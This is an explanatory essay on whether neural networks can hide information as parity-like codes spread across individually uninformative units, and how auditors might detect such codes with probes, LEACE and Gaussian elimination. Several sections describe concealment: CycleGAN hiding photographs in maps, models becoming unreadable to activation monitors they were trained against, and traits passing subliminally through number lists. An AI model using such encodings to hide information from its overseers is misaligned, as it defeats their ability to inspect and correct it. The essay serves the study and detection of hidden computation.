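*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine inputs by multiplying them along the branches of a tree. It examines their loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a height above every possible setting of the weights. The paper proves that, among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the landscape has no valleys that would trap training above the lowest one, even when the target is a parity. Training is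 difficult because parts of the landscape are nearly flat. Around the point where a network has half learned a parity of *n* bits, moving the weights by a small distance ε lowers the loss by an amount on the order of ε^(*n*/2) at most. For 20 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is about one ten-billionth.

Transformers, the networks an auditor is most likely to face, may be especially poor at learning complex parities. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simpler feedforward networks on parities of half the bits in a string. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels but did worse on long strings, even when the parity predicted the label perfectly. Paren tried doubling the transformer's width, doubling the training steps and using 30 times as many examples, and got worse results. Accuracy on the training examples also stayed low then, so the transformer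 was learning too slowly rather than failing to generalize. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used dropout, which itself discourages high-order parities.

*Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble without labels. They trained networks to reproduce patterns of error signals from a quantum error-correcting code. Every valid pattern has an even number of signals. When errors were frequent, small parts of a valid pattern looked just like parts of an invalid one. On a 7-by-7 grid, a network failed to learn that the total must be even once the error rate passed 10.9%.

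### When any code will do

All these results concern a parity fixed from outside the network. When a network hides something, however, training shapes both the encoder, which writes the shares, and the reader, and nobody has specified which units must carry the shares. If any five of 1,000 units will do, there are 8 × 10¹² acceptable groups instead of one, and the proof based on searching for a single group no longer applies. Random starting weights will slightly favour some groups, and training could strengthen whichever groups they favour.

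But the encoder and reader still have to develop together. A share is useless until the reader combines it with the others, and combining units doesn't help until they carry shares. Barak and colleagues' simplest network has this problem even with a fixed parity. It multiplies *k* weighted sums, so the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other *k* − 1 sums.

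Extending their calculation to an encoder gives a rough idea of the cost. Let each share pass through one encoder weight and one reader weight, and let the reader multiply the results. Assume, generously, that the encoder can already combine the hidden quantity with its masks. The hidden quantity then reaches the output with a strength equal to the product of all 2*k* weights, and the gradient on each weight is the product of the other 2*k* − 1. If every weight starts at 0.1, the gradients are:

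| Units carrying the hidden quantity | Gradient on each weight |
|---|---|
| 1 (not hidden) | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.000000001 |

The open version therefore grows first. Once it works, learning the others would reduce the loss very little, so their gradients shrink further. Paren describes the same effect with input features, where a network that can already predict the label from an easy feature may never learn a harder one.

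This suggests that ordinary training will encode a useful quantity in single units, or spread it across many units as weak signals, long before it finds a parity. If a developer penalizes every unit that reveals the quantity, the next easiest option is a code of order 2. A penalty on single units creates no pressure toward higher orders. These are inferences from a simplified model, and real neurons don't simply multiply their inputs.

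Radio engineering provides an example of an encoder and reader trained together. Jiang, Kannan and colleagues (2019), in *Turbo Autoencoder*, trained one network to turn a 100-bit message into three streams of 100 numbers and another to recover the message after random noise had corrupted the streams. In one version, each number had to be +1 or −1. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, found that, away from the ends of the message, each of this version's output bits depends on five neighbouring message bits. In the second stream, the output bit is exactly the parity of four of those bits. In the first, it is the opposite of the parity of all five for 29 of the 32 possible combinations of those bits.

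According to these formulas, no single output bit predicts any message bit correctly more than 17 times in 32, where chance is 16. But a bit from the first stream and the bit at the same position in the second together predict one message bit correctly 29 times in 32. Gradient descent had found a code in which each output bit alone gives almost no information about any message bit, even though the aim was to protect the message from noise, not to hide it.

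Gradient descent needed a lot of help, though. Jiang and colleagues report that training the encoder and decoder at the same time tended to get stuck, so they trained them in turn. They needed batches of more than 500 examples, and they first let the outputs take any value before restricting them to two values. They also copied the overall structure from turbo codes, which engineers had designed by hand. An ordinary fully connected encoder and decoder did worse than repeating each bit.

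Devroye and colleagues also trained an encoder on its own for 16-bit messages, while a program calculated the best possible decoding at every step. The encoder settled on a code in about 200 steps. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty comes from waiting for the reader to learn, although such short messages also make the problem easier.

### Reaching high orders one step at a time

A network can learn a high-order parity more easily if lower orders help on the way. Consider the target

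*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

The first term is correlated with *x*₁ alone, so training finds it immediately. Once the network represents *x*₁, the second term requires one new bit, and the third requires one more. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call functions like this staircases. They later defined a function's "leap" as the largest number of new bits that training must find at once. This target has a leap of 1, while *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ alone has a leap of 3. By the estimate that Kou and colleagues cite, training with 1,000 bits takes on the order of 1,000 examples for a leap of 1 and a million for a leap of 3.

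The lower steps of a staircase reveal the code, because *x*₁ is correlated with the target. To end up with a hidden code, training would have to learn these steps and then remove them. Something like this happened in the radio encoder. Devroye and colleagues found that parities of a single message bit dominated the output at the start of training, and that parities of several bits later replaced them. They suggest a possible link to staircases but note that the setups differ.

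Attempts to prevent hiding could also supply the intermediate steps that training normally lacks. Suppose a developer first penalizes single units that reveal the hidden quantity, then pairs, then triples. Each penalty would push the network off its current code when it already had a working encoder and reader, which might need only one more share. This is speculation, but it follows the logic of the staircase results, and it is a reason to be careful about training against the same tests that an auditor will use later.

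*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much intermediate steps can help. The researchers gave a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, strings of 16 bits. For each bit, the model had to write a bit of its own choice and then a running parity of everything so far. A random answer had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely correct, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, had almost nothing to reinforce. It failed even after the model had trained on 1,024 worked examples. The researchers then showed the model all but the last step of the solution and gradually revealed less. The model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

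The last parity covers 32 bits, but the task required the model to write down every intermediate parity. The loss on a hidden quantity doesn't reward intermediate parities, because getting the parity of four of five shares right doesn't improve the output until the fifth is in place.

Gradient descent can also learn a parity more easily when its bits take one value more often than the other. If each bit is +1 three times out of four, a parity of three bits is correlated with each of them, and gradient descent can find them one at a time. Real units are rarely on for exactly half of all inputs, so many parities in real networks should be easier to learn than the theory for fair bits suggests, though single-unit tests would also reveal some information about them.

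### What noise does to a code

A parity is fragile because one wrong share reverses it. Let each share flip with probability 0.05. It is right 95% of the time and reversed 5% of the time, so on average it keeps 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of its signal. If the flips are independent, a parity of *k* shares keeps 0.9^*k*:

| Shares | Signal left | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
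| 5 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 50.3% |

A population code barely notices the same noise. A thousand weak on-off units that together allow 94% accuracy would still allow 92%.

Noise makes a parity harder to learn as well as harder to read. In a toy model, Kumar and colleagues found that the gradient shrinks as (1 − 2*r*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of bits and *r* is the probability that each one flips. With *r* = 0.05, this is again 0.9^*n*. Even without random noise in a forward pass, interference between features in superposition could flip a share if its two values are close together.

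Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, so a parity gets a useful signal only when all of its shares survive. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) proved in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that a dropout rate of *p* reduces the learning signal from an interaction of *k* units to (1 − *p*)^*k* of its original size. At a rate of 10%, that gives the same figures as in the table. In one experiment, they gave a set of news texts an extra category, which a network could recognise only by combining *k* extra inputs. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for one input to 0.125 for three. Neither weight decay, which keeps weights small, nor stopping training early specifically discouraged interactions.

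Lengerich and colleagues argue that dropout weakens the signal from larger groups of units enough to roughly cancel the growth in the number of possible groups. But in a wide layer, the number of groups grows much faster than the signal weakens. A thousand units form about 333 times as many triples as pairs, while 10% dropout makes the signal from each triple only 10% weaker than the signal from a pair. Large language models also mostly do without dropout during their main training, so an auditor can't count on it to have prevented a code. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that models with up to 1.4 billion parameters performed better without dropout.

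Low-precision arithmetic, which developers use to save time and memory, should affect some codes much more than others. Rounding activations to the nearest half turns both 0.9 and 1.0 into 1.0, which would erase a code hidden in such small differences, but shares that are clearly on or off would survive. Rounding during training can also turn very small gradients into zero, and Barak and colleagues note that the statistical-query bound applies again when gradients aren't accurate enough. This should hinder high-order codes most, since their first gradients are the smallest.

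A network could protect a code with redundancy. In the radio encoder, each message bit away from the ends influences 14 output bits, so the decoder can tolerate errors in some of them. Spare shares, as in Shamir's scheme, would also help, but they improve an auditor's chances of finding the secret. If any five of ten shares are enough to recover it, 252 groups of five units reveal it, compared with one group if there are only five shares.

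## What have trained networks been found to do?

In theory, ordinary training should spread a useful quantity over many units as weak signals long before it finds a parity. Researchers have analyzed several trained networks that seemed to contain something as a whole that could not be found in their parts, and most fit that expectation.

A part can look innocent for three reasons. It may be uninformative, meaning it has zero mutual information with the hidden quantity when read alone. It may be weakly informative, meaning it carries a little information about that quantity, like a neuron in a population code. Or it may be unread, meaning it carries the information but nobody has looked for it, or nothing in the network uses it.

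### Addition by waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It had a single layer with 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add pairs it hadn't seen.

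The network adds by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. If you turn the hand by *a* marks and then by *b* marks, it points to *a* + *b*, and going past the top takes care of the "modulo 113". The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The frequency *k* is the number of marks the hand moves when *a* goes up by one. The network then combines the two angles with a school formula:

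cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It uses a similar formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct.

One dial isn't enough. At frequency 14, eight steps turn the hand by 112 marks, almost a full circle, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up the scores. If all five have equal weight, the scores are:

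| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

A wrong answer can score high on some of the dials but not on all of them. The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16, and its total is just over half that of the right answer.

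Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the network's 512 neurons each closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged performance, while removing any other frequency did no damage. When the researchers removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

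He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the neurons' contributions combine. They used a simpler network, also with 512 neurons, that adds modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency and one phase φ, which is the angle at which its dial starts. The random starting weights largely decide which frequency it gets. Apart from a factor that depends on *a* − *b*, the neuron adds this to the score of answer *c*:

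cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)

Only the first term points to the right answer. The other two depend on φ, and training spreads the phases evenly around the circle, so these terms cancel when the outputs of many neurons add up. One flaw remains even in an ideal network of this kind. For 3 + 9, the network raises the scores of 6 (twice 3) and 18 (twice 9) half as much as that of the right answer, 12.

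A single neuron's activation in this network still depends on the sum. The trained network makes no mistakes when squaring replaces ReLU, and squaring makes this relationship easy to calculate. With squaring, a neuron's average activation over all pairs with the same sum *s* is proportional to 1 + cos(*ws* + 2φ), the same form as the firing rate of the monkeys' motor cortex cells. It ranges from nearly zero for some sums to nearly twice the overall average for others, so anyone who tested one neuron against the sum would find the connection.

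The neurons are therefore weakly informative, and the network uses a population code rather than secret sharing. Even so, an accurate label for one of these neurons, such as "responds in waves to both numbers", could leave out the addition. Nanda and colleagues had to split the activations into waves before they could see the method. Tests of behaviour would also have missed the mechanism for a while, because the network built most of it between passes 1,400 and 9,400, when its loss on new pairs had hardly moved.

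### A car among dog neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. This neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. That layer has no neuron just for cars, so the car feature seems to be spread over the dog neurons. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons, because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture and a later layer could distinguish them.

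Cammarata found in 2026 that no later neuron reads the combination of units labelled "dog" that was said to carry a car. If a later part of the network did read it, ordinary training would have produced something close to concealed computation spread across innocent-looking units. The team had shown only this one circuit of its kind, and Cammarata knows of no second one in print.

Each dog neuron also responded to cars, which anyone could have found by showing the network pictures of cars. The network just didn't read the neurons' combined car signal. So although that signal was spread across several neurons, the circuit is not an example of hidden computation.

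Cammarata also has a different explanation for why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

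Something similar happened with a toy network that appeared to calculate 100 functions with only 50 neurons. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, its advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs in its training targets, and disappeared when the researchers removed it. Trained networks can still use superposition, as the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues did.

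### Synergy between attention heads

Synergy is information that no part gives alone, so reports of it in language models sound like direct evidence of hidden codes. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between attention heads. They had several models write 100-token replies and recorded the strength of each head's output at each token. They then estimated how much information each pair of heads carried only together, both at one token and at the next.

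Pairs of heads were relatively synergistic in the middle layers and relatively redundant near the input and output. In a small model with saved training checkpoints, this pattern was missing at the start and developed during training. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off at random, and adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads hurt performance at mathematics more than adding it to other heads.

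These results don't rule out that a single head could reveal something an auditor would care about. The information measured was about the heads' own next activity, not about a fact in the text or the model's answer. The researchers also reduced each head's output, a list of many numbers, to its overall length, so a head could carry a fact openly in the direction of its output while the length stayed the same. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and they did not measure ordinary neurons.

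Their ranking is also relative. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other, so a head near the top may still reveal a lot on its own, as each input of an AND gate does about the gate's output.

The definition of redundancy could also make parts that don't interact look synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the formula of Williams and Beer, which assigns one bit of redundancy to a copy of two independent bits and must then assign one bit of synergy to balance the total. Two unrelated parts would therefore look synergistic if each stored a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and repeated it at the next step. The version for measurements over time divides these amounts further, but a positive score still wouldn't show that either part is uninformative.

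### Synergy between steps, pictures and inputs

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, studied the written steps by which a model reasons towards an answer, rather than the units of a network. They turned each step into a numerical summary and estimated how much of the step's information about the final answer was unique, redundant or synergistic, given the steps before it. They wanted to find steps that merely repeat earlier ones. On a set of steps that people had marked as redundant or not, their measure was over 10 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives they tried.

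Their example of synergy is a problem whose answer is 3*x* + 2*y*, where one step computes 3*x* and another computes 2*y*. Both steps are in plain text that anyone can read. Neither step gives the answer alone, but each gives part of it. If *x* and *y* are random digits from 0 to 9, the answer contains 5.3 bits of information, and each step by itself provides 2.0 of them.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use "feature synergy" in yet another sense, to mean that a combination of neurons is easier to interpret than its parts. They scored single neurons and combinations by the similarity of the five pictures that activated each most. Combinations scored higher than single neurons in an image network, and the researchers found much the same in recordings from the brain. They didn't ask whether the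 single neurons lacked information, and a neuron that responds to both cars and cats clearly has some about each.

Training can also reward synergy explicitly. In *A general framework for interpretable neural learning*, Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) built "infomorphic" networks, in which each neuron receives two kinds of input and has its own training goal. The goal is a weighted sum of the unique, redundant and synergistic information that the two inputs provide about the neuron's output, and the designer chooses the weights.

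In their main experiments, however, the goals mostly reward redundant or unique information. In one, eight neurons received images in which each of eight bars appeared half the time, and each neuron was trained to encode information that the others didn't. Nearly all of them learned to encode a different bar. This is the opposite of secret sharing, because each neuron's output reveals one bit on its own.

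Synergy has a large weight only in a small extra demonstration, whose neurons respond to differences between an observation and a prediction. The synergy is between a single neuron's two inputs, and that neuron's output shows the result. In the Belgian shop's network, such a neuron would fire on mismatches, so it is the unit an auditor would hope to find. Infomorphic neurons are individually informative, and nobody has yet used the method to train a group of neurons that are each uninformative on their own.

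### Networks that learn to encrypt

Training comes closest to secret sharing when the loss includes an eavesdropper's performance. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three networks together. Alice receives a random message and a random key of the same length (16, 32 or 64 bits) and outputs that number of values. Bob is trained to recover the message from these values and the key, and Eve is trained to recover it from the values alone.

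Eve's loss is the number of message bits she gets wrong. Alice and Bob's loss has one term for Bob's errors and another for Eve's success:

(*N*/2 − Eve's errors)² / (*N*/2)²

Here *N* is the message length. The second term is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, as she would by guessing. Abadi and Andersen didn't reward Alice and Bob for making Eve wrong on every bit, because she could then flip all her answers and be right. Training alternated between the two sides, with twice as many steps for Eve.

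Alice and Bob learned to communicate while keeping Eve close to guessing, although nobody had given them a method of encryption. Eve still usually recovered slightly more than half the bits, partly because the loss gives gradient descent only a weak signal for removing such a small leak. For a 16-bit message, Alice and Bob's loss rises by only 1/64 if Eve gets 9 bits right, compared with 1 if she gets all 16.

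Alice's output and the key work like two shares of the message. The key is random, so it reveals nothing by itself, and the output reveals almost nothing without the key. Abadi and Andersen suggested using this scheme inside a single network to keep one component from relying on information such as a person's gender, while a later component with the key could still recover that information. Alice's output would then be a layer of activations, and even the entire layer would reveal little without the key.

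Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, investigated what such networks learn. They pointed out that defeating another neural network is weak evidence of security. So they built a network simple enough to inspect, in which the ideal method, XOR with the key, was easy to learn. The network turns a 0 into an angle of zero and a 1 into a half turn, then adds the angles using adjustable weights. Two half turns make a full turn, which is the same as zero, so adding the angles for a message bit and a key bit gives their XOR.

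They trained it in three ways:

| Training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| No eavesdropper | To communicate without any secure encryption. One run just swapped some message bits and ignored the key |
| Abadi and Andersen's Eve | Encryption that kept Eve out but was insecure |
| A stronger Eve | XOR with the key, in most runs |

The stronger Eve chooses two messages, sees the encrypted version of one, and has to say which message it came from. This is much easier than recovering a random message, so even a small leak helps her. Coutinho and colleagues conclude that the original Eve's task was too hard to force Alice and Bob to use a secure method.

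XOR with a fresh random key is the two-share code, so gradient descent can find a code in which each part alone is uninformative. But the designers helped it a lot here by supplying a fresh random key for every message, making XOR easy for the network to represent, and training the network against an opponent that could exploit small leaks. The code also split each message bit into only two shares.

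Eve failed because she wasn't allowed to see the key. A language model would have to make its key from the input, and an auditor with full access would see it, so the auditor would fail only by not thinking to combine the key with the right units.

### A photograph inside a map

Training can reward concealment even when the loss has no explicit term for it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studies a pair of networks that translate between aerial photographs and street maps. One turns a photograph into a map, and the other turns the map back into a photograph. The loss rewarded maps that looked real and restored photographs that matched the originals.

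These aims conflict, because a real map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Chu and colleagues noticed that restored photographs contained roof details missing from the map. The first network had written these details into the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the second had learned to read it. Adding slight noise to the map spoiled the restoration. The researchers could also calculate a faint pattern that, when added to a map, made the second network produce an entirely different photograph of their choice.

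The parts in this case are pixels of an output picture rather than units. Chu and colleagues didn't measure what single pixels reveal, but increasing the contrast made the pattern visible, so people looking at the map normally had simply not noticed the hidden photograph. The loss penalised visible changes but not informative ones, so one would also expect the network to make many small changes that each carry a little of the photograph.

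In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019), Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko tried to prevent this, partly by adding noise to the translated picture during training so that a faint message would no longer get through reliably.

### Attributes that one classifier could no longer find

Some developers want a network to ignore attributes such as the race or gender of a text's writer. A common approach in the 2010s was to train an opposing classifier to predict the attribute from the network's activations, while training the network to make that classifier fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg tested this approach on networks that processed social media posts.

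By the end of training, the opposing classifier did no better than chance on new texts. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the network and trained a fresh classifier on the same activations, the new classifier predicted the attribute substantially better than chance. Making the opposing classifier stronger, or using several at once, reduced the leak but didn't reliably remove it.

A likely reason is that each time the opponent learned where the attribute was, the network changed its activations, and the opponent had to start learning again. A fresh classifier trains on activations that no longer change. Abadi and Andersen had taken the same precaution by training new versions of Eve after Alice and Bob had finished training.

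The attribute was still present in the activations, but one particular classifier had failed to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg gave their classifiers all the activations together, so their results don't show how much each unit revealed, but the results can be explained without assuming that the network encoded the attribute as a parity.

Two years later, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues replaced the contest with a direct calculation in *Null It Out*. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the attribute well. Non-linear classifiers could still recover some information about it.

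Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to have a similar weakness. Training a model against a monitor that reads its activations can also make the model unreadable to that monitor.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out everything except numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

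The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and it also disappeared when the student saw the lists in its prompt instead of training on them. Other language models that examined the lists couldn't reliably detect the trait. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any capable reader could understand.

A short calculation shows how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose that the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. For a given input, let *J* be the table that says how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student trains to copy those outputs, with the squared difference as its loss, gradient descent moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. How far that takes the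 student towards the teacher depends on

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

Because a square is never negative, each example either moves the student a little towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction, whatever the example is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. When the student trains on numbers drawn at random from the teacher's scores, the result holds only on average. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the product is no longer a square and may be negative.

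Here the trait is spread across thousands of training examples, each a list, rather than across units. Gradient descent combines the examples, outside any forward pass. Accurate labels for every neuron in the teacher or student would not prevent this, and the labels would still be correct, because the trait is hidden in the dataset.

Each example carries a little information about the trait, since the examples' small effects add up and no special combination of them is needed. Someone with the original model could measure this by calculating how probable each list is with and without the instruction to love owls. On average, the teacher's lists would be more probable with the instruction. People and other models that only read the lists can't make this comparison, so they don't detect the trait.

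The effect doesn't occur in every model. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) repeated the experiment with two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model. The 9-billion-parameter version acquired the animal preferences, but the 2-billion-parameter version showed no meaningful effect for any of the five most popular animals. Where its preference for an animal did rise, lists made for other animals raised it just as much.

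The trait may be easier to find in the trained student than in its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow topics. The training left strong traces in the activations, which revealed the topic even when the models read only the first few words of random text. Shone and Dunlap also applied their neuron-by-neuron comparison to subliminal learning. An auditor with both versions of a model can therefore search for a trait that nobody could see in any of the training examples.

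## Which joint methods work when the auditor knows what to look for?

An auditor who suspects a particular secret can often work out its value for each test input. In the shop's case, the auditor writes some emails as an inspector and others as a customer, and so knows *H* for every email. The auditor then runs the emails through the network and records a layer of 1,000 units. Suppose each unit is on for half of the emails, independently of the others. Suppose also that the writer is an inspector exactly when an odd number of three particular units are on, and that the auditor doesn't know which three.

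### Linear probes

A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, can find a feature that lies along a direction, because the direction supplies the weights. It can also find a population code, with up to 94% accuracy on 1,000 independent units that each have a separation of 0.1. But on the three shares, a linear probe trained in the usual way gets only 50% of new emails right. Each share is on for half of the inspectors' emails and half of the customers', so giving it a weight doesn't help.

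A weighted sum can do better if the auditor already knows the three units. Guessing "inspector" whenever at most one of them is on is right for six of the eight on-off patterns. Training doesn't find this rule because the total is three times as far from the cut-off when the rule is wrong as when it is right, and the usual loss penalizes those confident mistakes enough to cancel the benefit of the correct guesses.

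### The theorem behind LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if each unit's average activation is the same for every value of *H*. This holds for every convex loss, meaning one for which replacing several predictions with their average never increases the average loss.

One direction of the proof starts with any linear probe. Replacing its predictions for inspectors' emails with their average, and doing the same for customers' emails, can't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Those averages are the same for both groups, so the probe now makes the same prediction for every email. The original probe therefore did no better than a constant guess.

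LEACE edits activations so that they meet this condition. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with *H*, and undoes the rescaling. Of the edits of this kind that work, it changes the activations least. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no quantity, LEACE removes at most one direction. Removing that one direction from the activations of the 1,000 weak units would defeat every linear probe.

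LEACE leaves the three shares unchanged because no unit correlates with *H*. The layer already meets the condition, although it still determines *H* completely. Belrose and colleagues suggest that linear methods may be enough for deep networks, because many features can usefully be described as directions. That is reasonable for ordinary features but fails for parity.

Even for linear readers, the guarantee concerns only average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank inputs better than chance. In the example, counting how many of the three shares are off ranks a random inspector's email above a random customer's email 56% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the whole set of inputs, so a linear probe trained only on emails from Wallonia could still detect the Belgian shop's mismatches.

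### Products of units

The auditor can add products of units to a probe's inputs. If each unit is written as +1 or −1, the product of the three shares is *H* or its opposite. Adding all 166 million products of three units helps because that product is among them, but adding all 499,500 products of two doesn't, because none of them correlates with *H*.

The auditor can test each triple in turn instead of fitting 166 million weights at once. A wrong triple has a one-in-two chance of matching *H* on each email, so after 40 emails the chance that even one wrong triple has matched every time is less than one in a thousand. The search takes a few billion simple steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer.

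This search also tolerates errors. If each share is wrong 5% of the time, the right triple still matches *H* on 86% of emails. With 200 emails, the best of the wrong triples would match on only about 70% by chance. The difficulty is the number of groups, which rises to 3 × 10²³ for a code of order 10.

A neural probe, which has its own layer of neurons between the activations and the answer, doesn't need a list of products. But finding the three units by gradient descent would take on the order of a million examples. The probe has to find those particular units, whereas the original network could use any group that worked. An auditor who stops training before the probe's accuracy suddenly rises would wrongly conclude that the layer contains nothing.

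An easier option is to probe later layers too. If the reader combines the three shares into one activation, a linear probe on the reader's layer will find it.

### Solving for the shares

When the shares are clean bits, the auditor can solve for them directly. Take a layer of only four units, and let *c*₁ be 1 if unit 1 is one of the shares and 0 if it isn't, and so on. Each email gives an equation, because adding up the *c*'s of the units that are on must give *H*, with 1 + 1 = 0 as in XOR:

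| Email | Units on | *H* | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 1 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 0 | *c*₃ + *c*₄ = 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and last equations cancels *c*₁ and *c*₂ and leaves *c*₃ = 1. The third equation then gives *c*₄ = 1, the second gives *c*₂ = 0, and the first gives *c*₁ = 1. The shares are units 1, 3 and 4. There were 16 possible groups at the start, and each email ruled out half of those that remained.

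This is Gaussian elimination. For 1,000 units, the auditor needs 1,000 equations, none of which can be derived from the others, and 1,010 random emails provide them about 99.9% of the time. The calculation takes around a billion simple steps, whether there are three shares or 500. High order defeats gradient descent and a search through groups, but it gives no protection against this method.

A solution to 1,000 equations proves little, since 1,000 independent equations in 1,000 unknowns have a solution even if the values of *H* are coin tosses. The auditor should test the solution on new emails. A meaningless solution would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing on 20 of 20 new emails.

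The method depends on *H* being a parity. Suppose instead that *H* is 1 when three units are all on or all off. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with a product standing for AND, this is

1 + *a* + *b* + *c* + *ab* + *ac* + *bc*

The auditor can treat every pair's AND as an extra unit and solve as before, but this creates about half a million unknowns, so the auditor needs at least that many emails. The auditor also needs the right cut-off for turning activations into bits. If a neuron stores its share in the difference between 0.9 and 1.0, recording only whether it fires would lose the share.

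### When some of the answers are wrong

Gaussian elimination fails if even a small proportion of the equations are wrong, because it adds many of them together. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) shows that errors build up in such a sum just as they do in a parity of noisy shares. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a sum of 100 equations is right only 50.001% of the time. Solving for one unit out of 1,000 typically means adding about 500 equations, so the result is effectively random.

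Finding the shares under these conditions is called learning parity with noise. Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer examples together by collecting many more of them. Their method divides each example's bits into blocks, then adds pairs of examples that agree on the last block, which turns that block into zeros. It repeats this for the next block until only one is left. With 1,000 units in five blocks of 200, each final sum contains only 16 examples and is right 59% of the time, which is enough if the auditor repeats the process and takes a majority vote. But finding enough matching pairs takes about 8 × 10⁶⁰ examples.

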